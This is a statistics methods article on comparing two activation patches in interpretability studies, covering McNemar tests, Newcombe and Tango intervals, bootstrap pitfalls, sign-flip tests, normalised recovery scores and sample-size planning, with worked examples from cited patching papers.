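All four have the same recovery rates and the same difference of 31.8 points, but two of the p-values are below 0.05 and two are above it, so the test result can't be determined from the totals alone.

Tai does not report the split, but the published interval for the difference, +13.6 to +50.0 points, narrows it down. Tai used a percentile bootstrap, so the interval covers the middle 95% of the differences in 5,000 resamples of the 22 problems. We can calculate the interval this procedure should give for each split. With 7–0, each of the 22 draws in a resample has a 7 in 22 chance of adding one to the clean patch's lead and cannot reduce it. The lead therefore follows a binomial distribution, whose middle 95% runs from 3 to 11. Dividing by 22 gives 13.6% to 50.0%, which matches the published interval. With 8–1,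 the middle 95% runs from 2 to 12, or 9.1% to 54.5%, and the other two splits give even wider intervals.

So the split was probably 7–0, which gives an exact p-value of 0.016. Tai does not report the split, so this is an inference from the interval. If it is right, the clean patch recovered every problem that the cross-layer patch did, plus seven more.

Totals alone are sometimes enough to show a difference. On the Llama3 few-shot problems, the clean patch recovered 70 of 100 and the cross-layer patch recovered 12. Even the split least favorable to the clean patch, with 70 problems recovered only by it and 12 only by the cross-layer patch, gives a p-value far below 0.001. Noise recovered 52 of the same problems. The possible splits between the clean patch and noise run from 18–0 to 48–30, so the exact p-value could be anywhere from below 0.00001 to about 0.054. The published interval of +8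 to +28 points is consistent with about 30 discordant pairs and a p-value near 0.001, but readers should not have to infer this when printing the four counts takes one line.

### The mid-p value and the large-sample test

The exact test is stricter than its nominal threshold because discordant pairs come in whole numbers. With nine discordant pairs, an 8–1 split gives p = 0.039 and a 7–2 split gives p = 0.18, so a researcher who rejects below 0.05 will make a Type I error 3.9% of the time, not 5%. With eight discordant pairs, only an 8–0 split is extreme enough to reject, and the error rate falls to 0.8%.

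The mid-p value reduces this strictness by counting only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. In practice, this means subtracting the observed split's probability once from the two-sided exact p-value:

mid-p = exact p − C(m, b)/2^m

For an 8–1 split, the mid-p value is 20/512 − 9/512, or 0.021. Five discordant pairs are now enough to get below 0.05 if they all favor the same patch, since 5–0 gives 0.031. For a tie, the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of the tie.

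According to 2018 lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), an ideal p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Exact p-values for counts are large too often. Mid-p values average one half under the null hypothesis and come close to the ideal, but they do not guarantee the stated error rate.

McNemar's original version is the asymptotic test, which replaces the coin-flip distribution with a normal curve:

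z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

For an 8–1 split, z is 7/3, or 2.33, and the p-value is 0.020. Some textbooks apply a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute value of b − c before dividing. The corrected test gives p-values close to those of the exact test and is similarly strict.

### Error rates over 9,595 scenarios

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version rejects a true null hypothesis at the 5% level. They covered 9,595 scenarios, combining 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 values of the shared success rate from 0 to 100%, and five strengths of association between the paired results. They calculated the error rates from the probabilities of all possible tables, so the rates contain no simulation noise.

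They also included an exact unconditional test, which considers every table that n pairs could produce instead of fixing the number of discordant pairs. It takes the largest p-value over all possible rates of discordance.

| Test | Mean error, all scenarios | Highest error | Scenarios above 5% | Mean, 10–30 pairs | Mean, 35–60 pairs | Mean, 65–100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.37% | 29% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
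| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 0% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | 0% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | 0% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 4.2% |

The mean error rates are low partly because the scenarios weight all success rates equally, including those near 0 and 100%, where discordant pairs are rare and no test can reject often. Fagerland and colleagues expect error rates in real studies to be closer to 5%. The weighting hardly affects the ranking of the tests, which was largely the same across scenarios.

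The asymptotic test's false-positive rate exceeded 5% in only 3.7% of the scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs, compared with 52% of those with 65 to 100, and the excess was always small. This result runs against the traditional advice to avoid the test in small samples. The mid-p test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, although its construction doesn't guarantee this.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test or the exact unconditional test for any situation, and the asymptotic test for anyone who can accept a false-positive rate that often slightly exceeds the chosen significance level. The unconditional test needed specialist software, whereas a spreadsheet can calculate the mid-p value. They advise against ever using the ordinary exact test, because its strictness reduces power, the chance of detecting a real difference. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to evaluating medical AI, notes that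 analysts often prefer the mid-p version in small and moderate samples.

The choice between exact, mid-p and asymptotic p-values can change the conclusion of a study the size of Tai's audit. Fagerland and colleagues give the example of 21 children tested for overreactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Two had the condition before and eight after, because seven developed it and one no longer had it. The exact p-value is 0.070, the mid-p value 0.039 and the asymptotic p-value 0.034.

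### When the exact test is worth its cost

The exact test keeps its false-positive rate at or below the threshold for any number of discordant pairs, any sample size and any threshold. The evidence for the mid-p test comes from a large grid of scenarios, all at the 5% level. The advice never to use the exact test therefore goes too far.

The mid-p test's error rate exceeds 5% for some numbers of discordant pairs. With five, the test rejects at 5–0 and 0–5, which together happen 6.25% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. With eight, it rejects at 8–0, 7–1, 1–7 and 0–8, and the rate is 7.0%. The rate is 3.1% with six and 1.6% with seven. A study's number of discordant pairs isn't known in advance, so its overall error rate is an average over these cases. That average stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios.

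Whether the average is good enough depends on the claim. Tai's procedure is meant to guarantee a limit on the chance of a wrong label, so it needs a test whose error rate is also guaranteed. A researcher who compares the clean patch with three controls might divide the 5% threshold among them and test each at 1.67%. Fagerland and colleagues did not examine that level, but the exact test remains valid there, and a 7–0 split just passes, with p = 0.0156.

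For an ordinary comparison of two patches, the mid-p test is the better default. Researchers should choose the test before they see the split. The exact p-value is always larger than the mid-p value, so anyone who calculates both and reports the smaller is using the mid-p test without saying so.

### Newcombe's interval

A p-value does not show how large the difference might be. The simplest interval for a paired difference is the Wald interval, which extends 1.96 paired standard errors on each side of the estimate. It has the same faults as the Wald interval for a single rate. For example, if the patches agree on every problem, b and c are both zero and the interval has no width.

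Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, compared ten methods, including one that combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. Write p̂₁ and p̂₂ for the two recovery rates, L₁ to U₁ and L₂ to U₂ for their Wilson intervals, and D for p̂₁ − p̂₂. The limits are

lower = D − √[(p̂₁ − L₁)² − 2φ(p̂₁ − L₁)(U₂ − p̂₂) + (U₂ − p̂₂)²]

upper = D + √[(U₁ − p̂₁)² − 2φ(U₁ − p̂₁)(p̂₂ − L₂) + (p̂₂ − L₂)²]

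The lower limit combines the room for the first rate to be lower with the room for the second to be higher, and the upper limit does the reverse. The term φ is the correlation between the two patches' results:

φ = (ad − bc)/√[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The interval accounts for the pairing through the correlation φ, and a positive φ makes it narrower. When ad is larger than bc, Newcombe subtracts n/2 from the numerator of φ and replaces a negative result with zero. This keeps a correlation estimated from few problems from narrowing the interval too much. If the denominator is zero, φ is set to zero.

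For the 7–0 split, the calculation runs as follows.

- Correlation: ad − bc is 3 × 12 − 7 × 0 = 36, and subtracting 11 leaves 25. The denominator is √(10 × 12 × 3 × 19) = 82.7, so φ is 0.302.
- Lower limit: the clean rate of 45.5% is 18.5 points above its Wilson lower limit, and the cross-layer rate of 13.6% is 19.7 points below its upper limit. The square root comes to 22.6 points, and 31.8 − 22.6 = 9.2.
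- Upper limit: the other two distances are 19.9 and 8.9 points. The square root comes to 19.2 points, and 31.8 + 19.2 = 51.0.

The interval for the difference runs from 9.2 to 51.0 points and excludes zero, although it uses the same two Wilson intervals that overlap.

Newcombe calculated coverage at 9,100 combinations of true rates and sample size, 100 for each n from 10 to 100. This interval contained the true difference 96.7% of the time on average, with a minimum of 90.3%. The Wald interval averaged 85.4%, with a minimum of 0.06%. That minimum occurs when discordant pairs are so rare that nearly every sample has none, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. The Wald interval performs much better when there are plenty of discordant pairs. For the 7–0 split, it runs from 12.4 to 51.3 points.

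The adjustment to φ is small, but without it worst-case coverage fell to 63.9%, even though mean coverage was almost exactly 95%.

Unlike most methods, Newcombe's formula also takes into account how many concordant pairs are joint successes and how many are joint failures. This usually changes the interval only slightly. With 50 pairs and a discordant split of 12–2, the interval is 5.6 to 32.9 points if the other 36 pairs are 20 joint successes and 16 joint failures, and 5.7 to 34.0 points if all 36 are joint successes.

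### Tango's interval

Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, extended Wilson's method of testing every candidate from single rates to paired differences. For a candidate difference λ, the test statistic is

z(λ) = (b − c − nλ)/√(n[2q + λ(1 − λ)])

Here q is an estimate of how often only the second patch succeeds, chosen to fit the data as well as possible if the true difference is λ. It has a closed formula:

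q = [√(B² + 8ncλ(1 − λ)) − B]/(4n), where B = (2n − b + c)λ − b − c

A computer searches for the two values of λ at which z(λ) equals 1.96 or −1.96, and these are the ends of the interval. For the 7–0 split, the interval runs from 12.2 to 52.7 points.

If two patches agree on every problem, the interval for the difference between them runs from −z²/(n + z²) to z²/(n + z²), with z equal to 1.96. For 22 problems that is 14.9 points either way, which is also the Wilson upper limit for no recoveries in 22. Two patches that agree on all 22 problems could therefore still have true recovery rates that differ by a sizeable amount.

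Tango simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 15 combinations of true rates and sample size, with 30, 50 or 80 pairs. Coverage of Tango's interval ranged from 94.3% to 98.4%, compared with 80.0% to 94.6% for the Wald interval. Its highest coverage came from settings in which one patch never succeeds where the other fails, the pattern a 7–0 split suggests. Tango's interval may therefore be a little wider than necessary for Tai's comparison.

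Holding the number of discordant pairs fixed works well for the coin-flip test but badly for an interval built from it, because another sample would contain a different number of them. Such an interval converts a Clopper–Pearson interval for the clean patch's share of the discordant pairs into a difference in rates. For seven wins out of seven, the share's interval is 59% to 100%, which converts to a difference of 5.8 to 31.8 points. The upper limit equals the estimate, so the interval excludes any larger true difference. In Tango's simulations, intervals of this type had coverage below 40% when one patch never succeeded where the other failed.

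In 2014 the three statisticians who had compared the McNemar tests reviewed 24 methods for paired proportions. They recommended the asymptotic and mid-p versions of the McNemar test for testing, and Tango's asymptotic score interval or two intervals with simpler formulas for the difference. *Paired contrasts*, a more recent guide to the R package ratesci, recommends a version of Tango's interval corrected for skewness. In the transplant example, the correction widens the interval only slightly, from [−51.7, −2.6] to [−52.8, −1.8] points.

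### When the test and the interval disagree

Researchers often take a p-value from one method and an interval from another, sometimes because their software doesn't provide both from the same method. PSIAIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* notes that the standard procedure in the statistics package SAS prints a McNemar test but no matching interval. The p-value and interval can then disagree about whether the difference could be zero. For the 21 children, all ten intervals without continuity adjustments in ratesci's guide exclude zero, although the exact p-value is 0.070. With a continuity adjustment, Tango's interval runs from −56.1 to +3.1 points, which includes zero and so agrees with the exact test.

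The four possible splits behind 10 and 3 out of 22 show the same thing. The intervals are in percentage points.

| Split | Exact p | Mid-p | Asymptotic p | Newcombe | Tango |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 9.2 to 51.0 | 12.2 to 52.7 |
| 8–1 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 5.3 to 53.3 | 6.1 to 54.3 |
| 9–2 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 3.5 to 54.4 | 2.5 to 55.9 |
| 10–3 | 0.092 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.3 to 56.4 | −0.3 to 57.4 |

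For the 7–0 split that Tai's interval implies, the clean patch did better by every method, and the methods differ by only a few points on how much better. With a 9–2 split, only the exact test fails to reject. With a 10–3 split, no test rejects and Tango's interval just includes zero, but Newcombe's just excludes it.

Even with large samples, asymptotic and exact p-values can fall on opposite sides of 0.05. Kotawala compares two language models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, that differ by 0.46 points on a benchmark of 10,042 questions. The asymptotic p-value for this difference is 0.049 and the exact one is 0.054. A conclusion that depends on which p-value a researcher reports is too fragile to rely on.

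Tango's interval excludes zero exactly when the asymptotic McNemar test is significant, apart from rounding, because Tango's statistic reduces to McNemar's, (b − c)/√(b + c), when the hypothesized difference λ is zero. A researcher who wants an interval and a test that agree can report those two. Either interval will nearly always agree with the mid-p test, and where it does not, the p-value will be close to 0.05.

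## When can a bootstrap interval for a paired difference be trusted?

Tai used a percentile bootstrap to get the interval of +13.6 to +50.0 points for the clean patch's lead over the cross-layer patch. The method is popular because the same short code works for recovery rates, logit differences and almost any other score. For yes-or-no results on 20 or 30 problems, Newcombe's and Tango's intervals are safer than the bootstrap. With 100 problems and a few dozen discordant pairs, the choice of method hardly matters. Continuous scores require more care, especially those divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

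### Resampling whole problems

For problem i, let D_i be the first patch's score minus the second's. With yes-or-no scores, D_i is 1, 0 or −1.

1. Draw n problems at random, with replacement, from the n in the study. Some problems will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, take both patches' results together.
3. Average the differences D_i.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.
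5. Sort the averages and read off the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

Resampling each patch's results separately is a common mistake because it discards the pairing. Suppose patch A recovers six of ten problems and patch B recovers four. The table shows the 95% bootstrap intervals for the difference in recovery rate, in percentage points, for two ways the successes might overlap.

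| Overlap | Whole problems resampled | Patches resampled separately |
|---|---|---|
| A recovers B's four problems and two more | 0 to 50 | −20 to 60 |
| A and B never recover the same problem | −40 to 80 | −20 to 60 |

Separate resampling gives the same interval in both rows because it uses only the two patches' totals. In the first row, the interval is too wide. B comes out ahead in 13% of the separate resamples, even though it never succeeds on a problem where A fails. In the second row, the interval is too narrow because the two patches tend to succeed on different problems, which makes the difference vary more than it would if their results were independent.

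### Faults in small samples

Even the correct version tends to be too narrow. The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the whole population, so it divides by n where the usual variance formula divides by n − 1. It also makes no allowance for having estimated the spread from few observations, which Student's t-distribution does. For the mean of 20 roughly normal differences, the ratio of the bootstrap interval's width to the correct width is

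√(19/20) × 1.960/2.093 = 0.913

so the interval is about 9% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval has about 93% coverage. With six problems the interval is 30% too narrow and coverage drops to about 87%. With 100 problems the shortfall is only 2%.

Yes-or-no scores add a second fault because every resampled difference is a multiple of 1/n. With 22 problems, the limits can only move in steps of 4.5 points. Tai treats a clean-patch advantage over noise as small if it is at most 25 points, and reports that the upper limit for the Qwen few-shot problems, 27.3 points, slightly exceeds this margin. That limit is 6/22 and the next one down is 5/22, or 22.7 points, so no limit closer to 25 was possible.

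The bootstrap also fails when discordant pairs are rare. If the two patches agree on every problem, every resample gives a difference of zero and the interval has no width. If there are four discordant pairs and one patch wins them all, a resample shows no difference only when it misses all four problems. This happens with probability (1 − 4/n)^n, which is below 1.9% for any n, so a 95% bootstrap interval always excludes zero after a 4–0 split. But the exact McNemar p-value for that split is 0.125, and the mid-p value is 0.0625.

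Drawing more resamples, such as 50,000 instead of Tai's 5,000, does not fix these problems. It only reduces the random error in locating the percentiles, which is already small. With 5,000 resamples, the share of averages below the true 2.5% point is accurate to about 0.2 percentage points.

How much the faults matter depends mostly on the number of discordant pairs. For the 7–0 split that Tai's interval implies, the bootstrap's lower limit is 13.6 points, compared with 12.2 for Tango's interval and 9.2 for Newcombe's. For the clean patch against noise on 100 Llama3 few-shot problems, Tai reports an interval of +8 to +28 points. A 24–6 split would fit that interval, and Newcombe's method would then give 7.5 to 27.9, within half a point of Tai's limits.

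### A simulated comparison and a Bayesian alternative

Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals for paired yes-or-no results. They drew a true success rate for each of two models uniformly between 0 and 100%, and a correlation between the models' answers that was usually positive, since hard questions tend to be hard for both. They then simulated both models' answers to the same 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With few questions, the bootstrap and normal-approximation intervals both contained the true difference much less often than they should have.

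Their Bayesian alternative uses the full table of paired outcomes. A program draws 10,000 candidate triples from the prior, each with a rate for A, a rate for B and a correlation. For each triple it works out the probabilities of the four possible outcomes: both succeed, only A, only B, or neither. It then weights the triple by the probability of the observed counts:

weight = P(both)^a × P(only A)^b × P(only B)^c × P(neither)^d

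Finally, it resamples the triples in proportion to their weights and takes the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates. The same draws also give the probability that A is better than B, which a confidence interval cannot.

This interval had good coverage at all four sizes, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same distributions that it uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tested it on rates drawn from other distributions and on fixed pairs of rates up to eight points apart. Overall, the Bayesian interval still did at least as well as the normal one. Their coverage was very similar when the two true rates were equal, and the Bayesian interval did better only as the gap between the rates grew.

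They also offer a simpler version that ignores the pairing. It draws each rate from its own Beta distribution and subtracts one from the other. For 10 and 3 recoveries out of 22, the differences average 29.2 percentage points rather than the observed 31.8, because the uniform priors pull both rates toward one half.

Bowyer and colleagues did not include Newcombe's or Tango's paired intervals in their experiment. They mention a Newcombe interval for two independent samples, but set it aside as harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. Their results are a good reason to avoid the bootstrap for small paired samples, but they don't show that a Bayesian model is the only remedy, and Newcombe's own coverage calculations suggest that it isn't.

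### What "paired-bootstrap Wilson" means

Tai twice refers to "paired-bootstrap Wilson" intervals or coverage, and recommends checking "Wilson upper bounds" on the clean patch's advantage. Read literally, this wording combines two methods. The plain Wilson formula doesn't apply to a paired difference. It uses a count of successes and a number of trials to calculate limits that always lie between 0 and 100%, but a paired difference isn't a count of successes and can be negative.

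Elsewhere, the paper clearly describes using Wilson intervals for single recovery rates and percentile bootstrap intervals for paired differences. The published limits for the differences fit this description, since those for 22 problems are all multiples of 1/22. A reader who wants a Wilson-type interval for the difference can use Newcombe's or Tango's.

Tai's limit on the probability of a wrong label holds only if each bootstrap interval has its stated coverage. The percentile bootstrap guarantees that coverage only approximately, and only in large samples. The audit's error limit is therefore approximate, and least reliable for the 22-problem cohort. Tai's separate argument about sample size uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any number of problems, but a 95% interval built from it would extend 27 points to each side of the estimate with 100 problems and 58 points with 22.

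### Three intervals for continuous scores

With a continuous score such as a logit difference, the steps of 1/n disappear and two patches almost never tie exactly. The narrowness remains. Suppose two patches differ by these amounts on six problems, in logits:

2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2

The mean difference is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.82. The percentile bootstrap gives an interval from about 0.3 to 1.5.

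The t-based interval is the mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and t comes from Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Here t is 2.571, and the interval runs from −0.01 to 1.71, so it just includes zero, while the percentile interval comfortably excludes it. If the differences are normally distributed, the t-based interval has exactly 95% coverage at any sample size. It is less reliable for skewed data, because it extends equally far in both directions and a single extreme value can inflate s.

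The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) addresses skewness instead. It keeps the bootstrap averages but reads them off at adjusted percentiles. One adjustment depends on how many of the averages fall below the original estimate. The other, called the acceleration, measures skewness, and for a mean it is

a = Σ(D_i − D̄)³ / (6 × [Σ(D_i − D̄)²]^1.5)

where D̄ is the mean difference. In the example a is only 0.02, so BCa reads off roughly the 3.3rd and 98.2nd percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. The interval is still about 0.3 to 1.5. BCa does not correct for the small sample, and it has to estimate skewness from the same few observations. In the medical imaging study described earlier, a bias-corrected bootstrap had lower coverage than the percentile version with 10 images.

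For 20 to 50 continuous differences without extreme outliers, the t-based interval is the better default. BCa becomes more useful when the sample is large enough to show a clear skew. Neither works well for yes-or-no scores. When Bowyer and colleagues used t-based intervals on yes-or-no results from two independent samples, coverage improved, but with very few questions the intervals became more than 100 points wide.

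### The sign-flip test

A sign-flip test avoids estimating the spread. If patches A and B are interchangeable, their results on any problem could equally well have been swapped, which would change the sign of D_i but not its size. The test therefore computes the total for every combination of signs and counts how many totals are at least as extreme as the observed one.

Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs. The differences above add up to 5.1, with only the 0.2 negative. Making them all positive gives 5.5, and making only the 0.3 negative gives 4.9, the next largest total after 5.1. So two combinations reach 5.1 or more, and their mirror images reach −5.1 or less. The two-sided p-value is therefore 4/64, or 0.0625, which agrees with the t-based interval rather than the bootstrap interval.

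With six problems, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which requires all six differences to have the same sign. For larger samples, software draws a few thousand random sign combinations instead of listing them all. The test is exact if the differences are symmetric around zero when the patches are equally good. Skewed differences can break this condition even if their true mean is zero.

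For yes-or-no scores, the sign-flip test is the exact McNemar test. Flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing, so only the discordant pairs affect the p-value. Each of them becomes +1 or −1 with equal probability, and their total is one patch's wins minus the other's. For the 7–0 split, the 15 tied problems can be ignored, and two of the 2⁷ = 128 sign combinations for the other seven are as extreme as the data, which gives the same p-value of 0.016 as before.

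### Normalised recovery scores

Many patching studies average the restored share, which is the change a patch produces divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This share is unreliable when the gap is small.

Suppose a patch raises the logit difference by exactly 1 on each of five problems, and recovery is that increase divided by the gap between the two runs. On four problems the gap is 5, so recovery is 0.2. On the fifth the gap is 0.1, so recovery is 10. The mean recovery is 2.16, far above the score on four of the five problems. A percentile bootstrap gives an interval from 0.2 to about 6.1, and its limits mainly reflect how many times the fifth problem appears in each resample. If the fifth gap had been −0.1, that problem's score would have been −10 and the mean would have been −1.84.

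Dividing the total change by the total gap is much more stable. In this example it gives 5/20.1, or 0.25. To bootstrap this ratio, the researcher resamples whole problems and recalculates both totals each time. The ratio measures something slightly different, because problems with larger gaps get more weight.

Researchers can also exclude problems with almost no gap, provided they set the minimum gap before seeing any patched results. The checklist for patching studies in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes confirming that the corruption measurably changes the model's behavior and establishing both baselines before patching. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, kept only items on which the clean run scored higher than the corrupted one. This prevents the score from changing sign but still allows very small gaps.

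Wang studied prompts that give a familiar word a temporary new meaning, with 32 items for four of the models and 14 for the fifth. Patching three positions with activations from the same item restored nearly all of the lost margin, with mean recovery between 0.92 and 1.06. Taking one of the three activations from a different item left the margin worse than no patch did. Wang also reports the raw changes, and ranking the damage by them gives a different order.

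| Model | Normalised recovery after the swap | Raw change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.26 | −7.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | −2.43 | −8.89 |

The swap looks worse for Qwen than for Gemma on the normalised scale, but the order reverses on the raw scale. The typical gap was smaller in Qwen, so dividing by it made the damage look larger. Anyone comparing models by normalised recovery should check the raw changes too.

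The spread of individual scores can also be much larger than their mean. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, patched models that had been forced to continue with a wrong answer. In Mistral 7B, mean recovery on one category of question was 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.96. Marín reasonably declined to treat this as evidence for a particular layer.

Marín also excluded a third model, whose mean recovery was around 1 or higher at every layer. The more convincing of the two reasons given is that, in that model's code, the saved activations did not line up with the layers receiving them. The other is that normalised recovery cannot legitimately exceed 1, but the formula allows this when a patch pushes the score past its clean value, and Wang treats values above 1 as overshoot.

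### 512 questions and six pairs

Two studies from 2026 show how much sample size matters. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether models consult an expert when doing so costs points. They copied activations between two versions of the same question, for example with and without a stated cost. They scored both the yes-or-no decision to consult and a continuous margin, the log-probability of consulting minus that of the most probable answer. They then subtracted the effect of an equally large random perturbation from each effect.

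They chose the patch sites on 128 questions and tested them on 512 others. Each test question appeared with its options labelled in two different orders, and they kept both versions together in the analysis instead of counting 1,024 independent questions. With 512 questions, the small-sample effect narrows the bootstrap interval by only about 0.3%.

The sign-flip tests by You and colleagues used 2,000 random combinations of signs for each of 72 tests. They applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The number of random draws matters here because it limits how small a p-value can be. If the observed data count as one of the combinations, as is usual, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, which becomes 0.036 when multiplied by 72. With 1,000 draws it would be 0.072, and no result could have passed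 at the 5% level. In 18 of 36 comparisons, they found significant effects on the margin in the predicted direction both when patching from the first version into the second and when patching from the second into the first.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) had far less data. One part of the study patched Gemma 2 2B on two families of forced-choice questions about policy texts, with six validation pairs per family. For questions about whether a text imposes a duty, patching the last prompt token at layer 7 gave a mean normalised recovery of 0.197, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.030 to 0.397 from 1,000 resamples.

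Six pairs can produce only 462 different resamples, ignoring order, so drawing more than 1,000 would add very little. The bootstrap interval is also about 30% too narrow by the calculation above. A t-based interval, estimated from the bootstrap interval's width, would run from roughly −0.07 to 0.46, which includes zero.

Yoo counted a site as a finding only if its mean recovery exceeded the 95th percentile of randomly chosen sites by more than 0.05 and its lower bootstrap limit exceeded the random sites' mean. The comparison with random sites is a useful safeguard, but the second requirement depends on the lower limit being accurate. A sign-flip test could not establish the result either. Its smallest possible p-value with six pairs is 0.031, which would not remain significant after correction for even two sites, and the search covered 26 layers and five kinds of token position.

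Yoo also repeated the test with different wording. Swapping the order of the answers raised recovery at layer 7 to 0.257, and layer 10 passed as well. Under a second prompt format, no site passed. The bootstrap interval could not reflect this sensitivity to format, because all its resamples came from six pairs in a single format. Yoo therefore describes the result as a narrow, prompt-sensitive candidate.

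## How many problems does it take to find a difference, or to rule one out?

A patching study with too few problems can miss a real difference between two patches or fail to show that they are roughly equal. Researchers can estimate both risks in advance from the size of difference they care about and how often they expect the two patches to give different results on the same problem.

### Power and the sample-size formula

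Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a given size and a 20% chance of missing it.

For two patches tried on the same problems, write D for the true difference and ψ for the true share of discordant pairs. Connor's formula from 1987, which Zarathu provides as R code, gives the number of problems for 80% power at the 5% level:

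n = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − D²)]² / D²

The standard error of the paired difference is √(ψ/n) if the patches are equally good and √((ψ − D²)/n) if they differ by D. The formula gives the n at which D equals 1.96 times the first standard error plus 0.84 times the second. With that many problems, if the true difference is D, the observed difference passes the significance threshold 80% of the time.

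For a true difference of 20 points, the answer depends heavily on ψ.

- 40% discordant: [1.96 × 0.632 + 0.84 × 0.600]² / 0.04 = about 76 problems
- 20% discordant: [1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.400]² / 0.04 = about 37 problems

In the first case, only the stronger patch succeeds on 30% of problems and only the weaker one on 10%. In the second, the weaker patch never succeeds where the stronger one fails, so the discordant share is 20%, the minimum for a 20-point difference. At the qualification rates in Tai's puzzle cohorts, finding 76 qualifying problems requires scanning about 180 for Qwen or 310 for Llama3.

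The formula is a normal approximation, but exact calculations give similar answers. With 37 problems and 20% discordance, the exact McNemar test has 78% power and the mid-p test 89%. With 76 problems and 40% discordance, we expect about 30 discordant pairs, split three to one. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, also estimates that detecting a three-to-one split takes about 30 discordant pairs. *Qistas* raised one set of test items from 30 pairs to 50 because 30 could reveal only extremely one-sided results.

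When the number of problems is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80% power.

| Problems | 20% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | 31.1 points |
| 50 | 17.3 points | 24.5 points |
| 100 | 12.4 points | 17.5 points |

If two conditions give different outcomes on 20% of problems, a study with 30 problems cannot detect any difference between their success rates with 80% power. The largest possible difference is 20 points, and detecting even that would take 37 problems.

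*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses a simpler version, 2.8 × √(ψ/n), to judge comparisons between video question-answering methods. In one comparison, 35 of 200 questions were discordant, so the smallest detectable difference was 8.3 points. Other comparisons had discordant shares of only 2.5 to 7.5%, so a 3.0-point gain there was more informative than a 3.5-point gain elsewhere.

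For continuous scores, the variance of the paired differences replaces ψ. With one run per problem, the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reduces to n = 7.85 × s²/D², where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the logit differences between two patches have a standard deviation of 0.82, as in the earlier example with six problems, detecting a mean difference of D = 0.5 takes about 21 problems.

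### Estimating the discordant share

Two patches with true recovery rates of 45% and 25% can have a discordant share anywhere from 20% to 70%, so the required sample can range from 37 to 135 problems. Tai's intervals imply discordant shares of about 44% and 30% for the clean patch against noise, so 40% is a reasonable guess for a similar study.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library whose closed-form power calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. The library's simulation mode accepts a correlation between them, so it is the better choice for patching.

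A researcher can also adjust the sample size after the study has started. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for a trial comparing two eye operations. Partway through, the statisticians count the discordant pairs without looking at which treatment each pair favored, estimate ψ, and recalculate the sample size. This does not raise the Type I error rate, because under the null hypothesis each discordant pair is equally likely to favor either treatment, however many pairs there are.

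They simulated a 15-point difference with 20% discordance. If they had known the discordance rate, ψ, from the start, they would have needed 72 pairs. When they estimated ψ after 15 pairs, the average total was 96, because so small a sample gives a poor estimate. When they estimated it after 60, the average total was 79. Power stayed between 83% and 86%. In a patching study, a script could count the disagreements in the first 30 problems and report only that number.

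### Typical sample sizes for the McNemar tests

Fagerland and colleagues also calculated how many pairs each version of the McNemar test needs for 80% power. They averaged over 15 combinations of success rate and association between the paired results.

| True difference | Mid-p | Exact | Asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 104 | 113 | 103 |
| 25 points | 43 | 49 | 42 |
| 35 points | 24 | 27 | 23 |

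They warn against using these averages to plan a study, because power depends heavily on the particular rates. For a 25-point difference, Connor's formula gives 29 problems if 25% of pairs are discordant and 73 if 60% are. The table is useful for comparing the tests, and shows that the exact test requires three to nine more pairs than the mid-p test.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

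A small study can reach significance only if the observed difference is large. With 30 problems, the smallest difference that can be significant on the exact McNemar test is 20 points, which occurs when there are six discordant pairs and all favor the same patch. If the true difference is 10 points, any significant result overstates its size at least twofold.

When a study has low power, its significant results tend to exaggerate the difference. Suppose the true difference is 10 points and 40% of pairs are discordant. By the normal approximation, a study of 30 problems has only about 14% power, and the significant results average about 28 points. The estimates from all such studies would average 10 points, but readers who see only the significant ones would think the difference was nearly three times as large.

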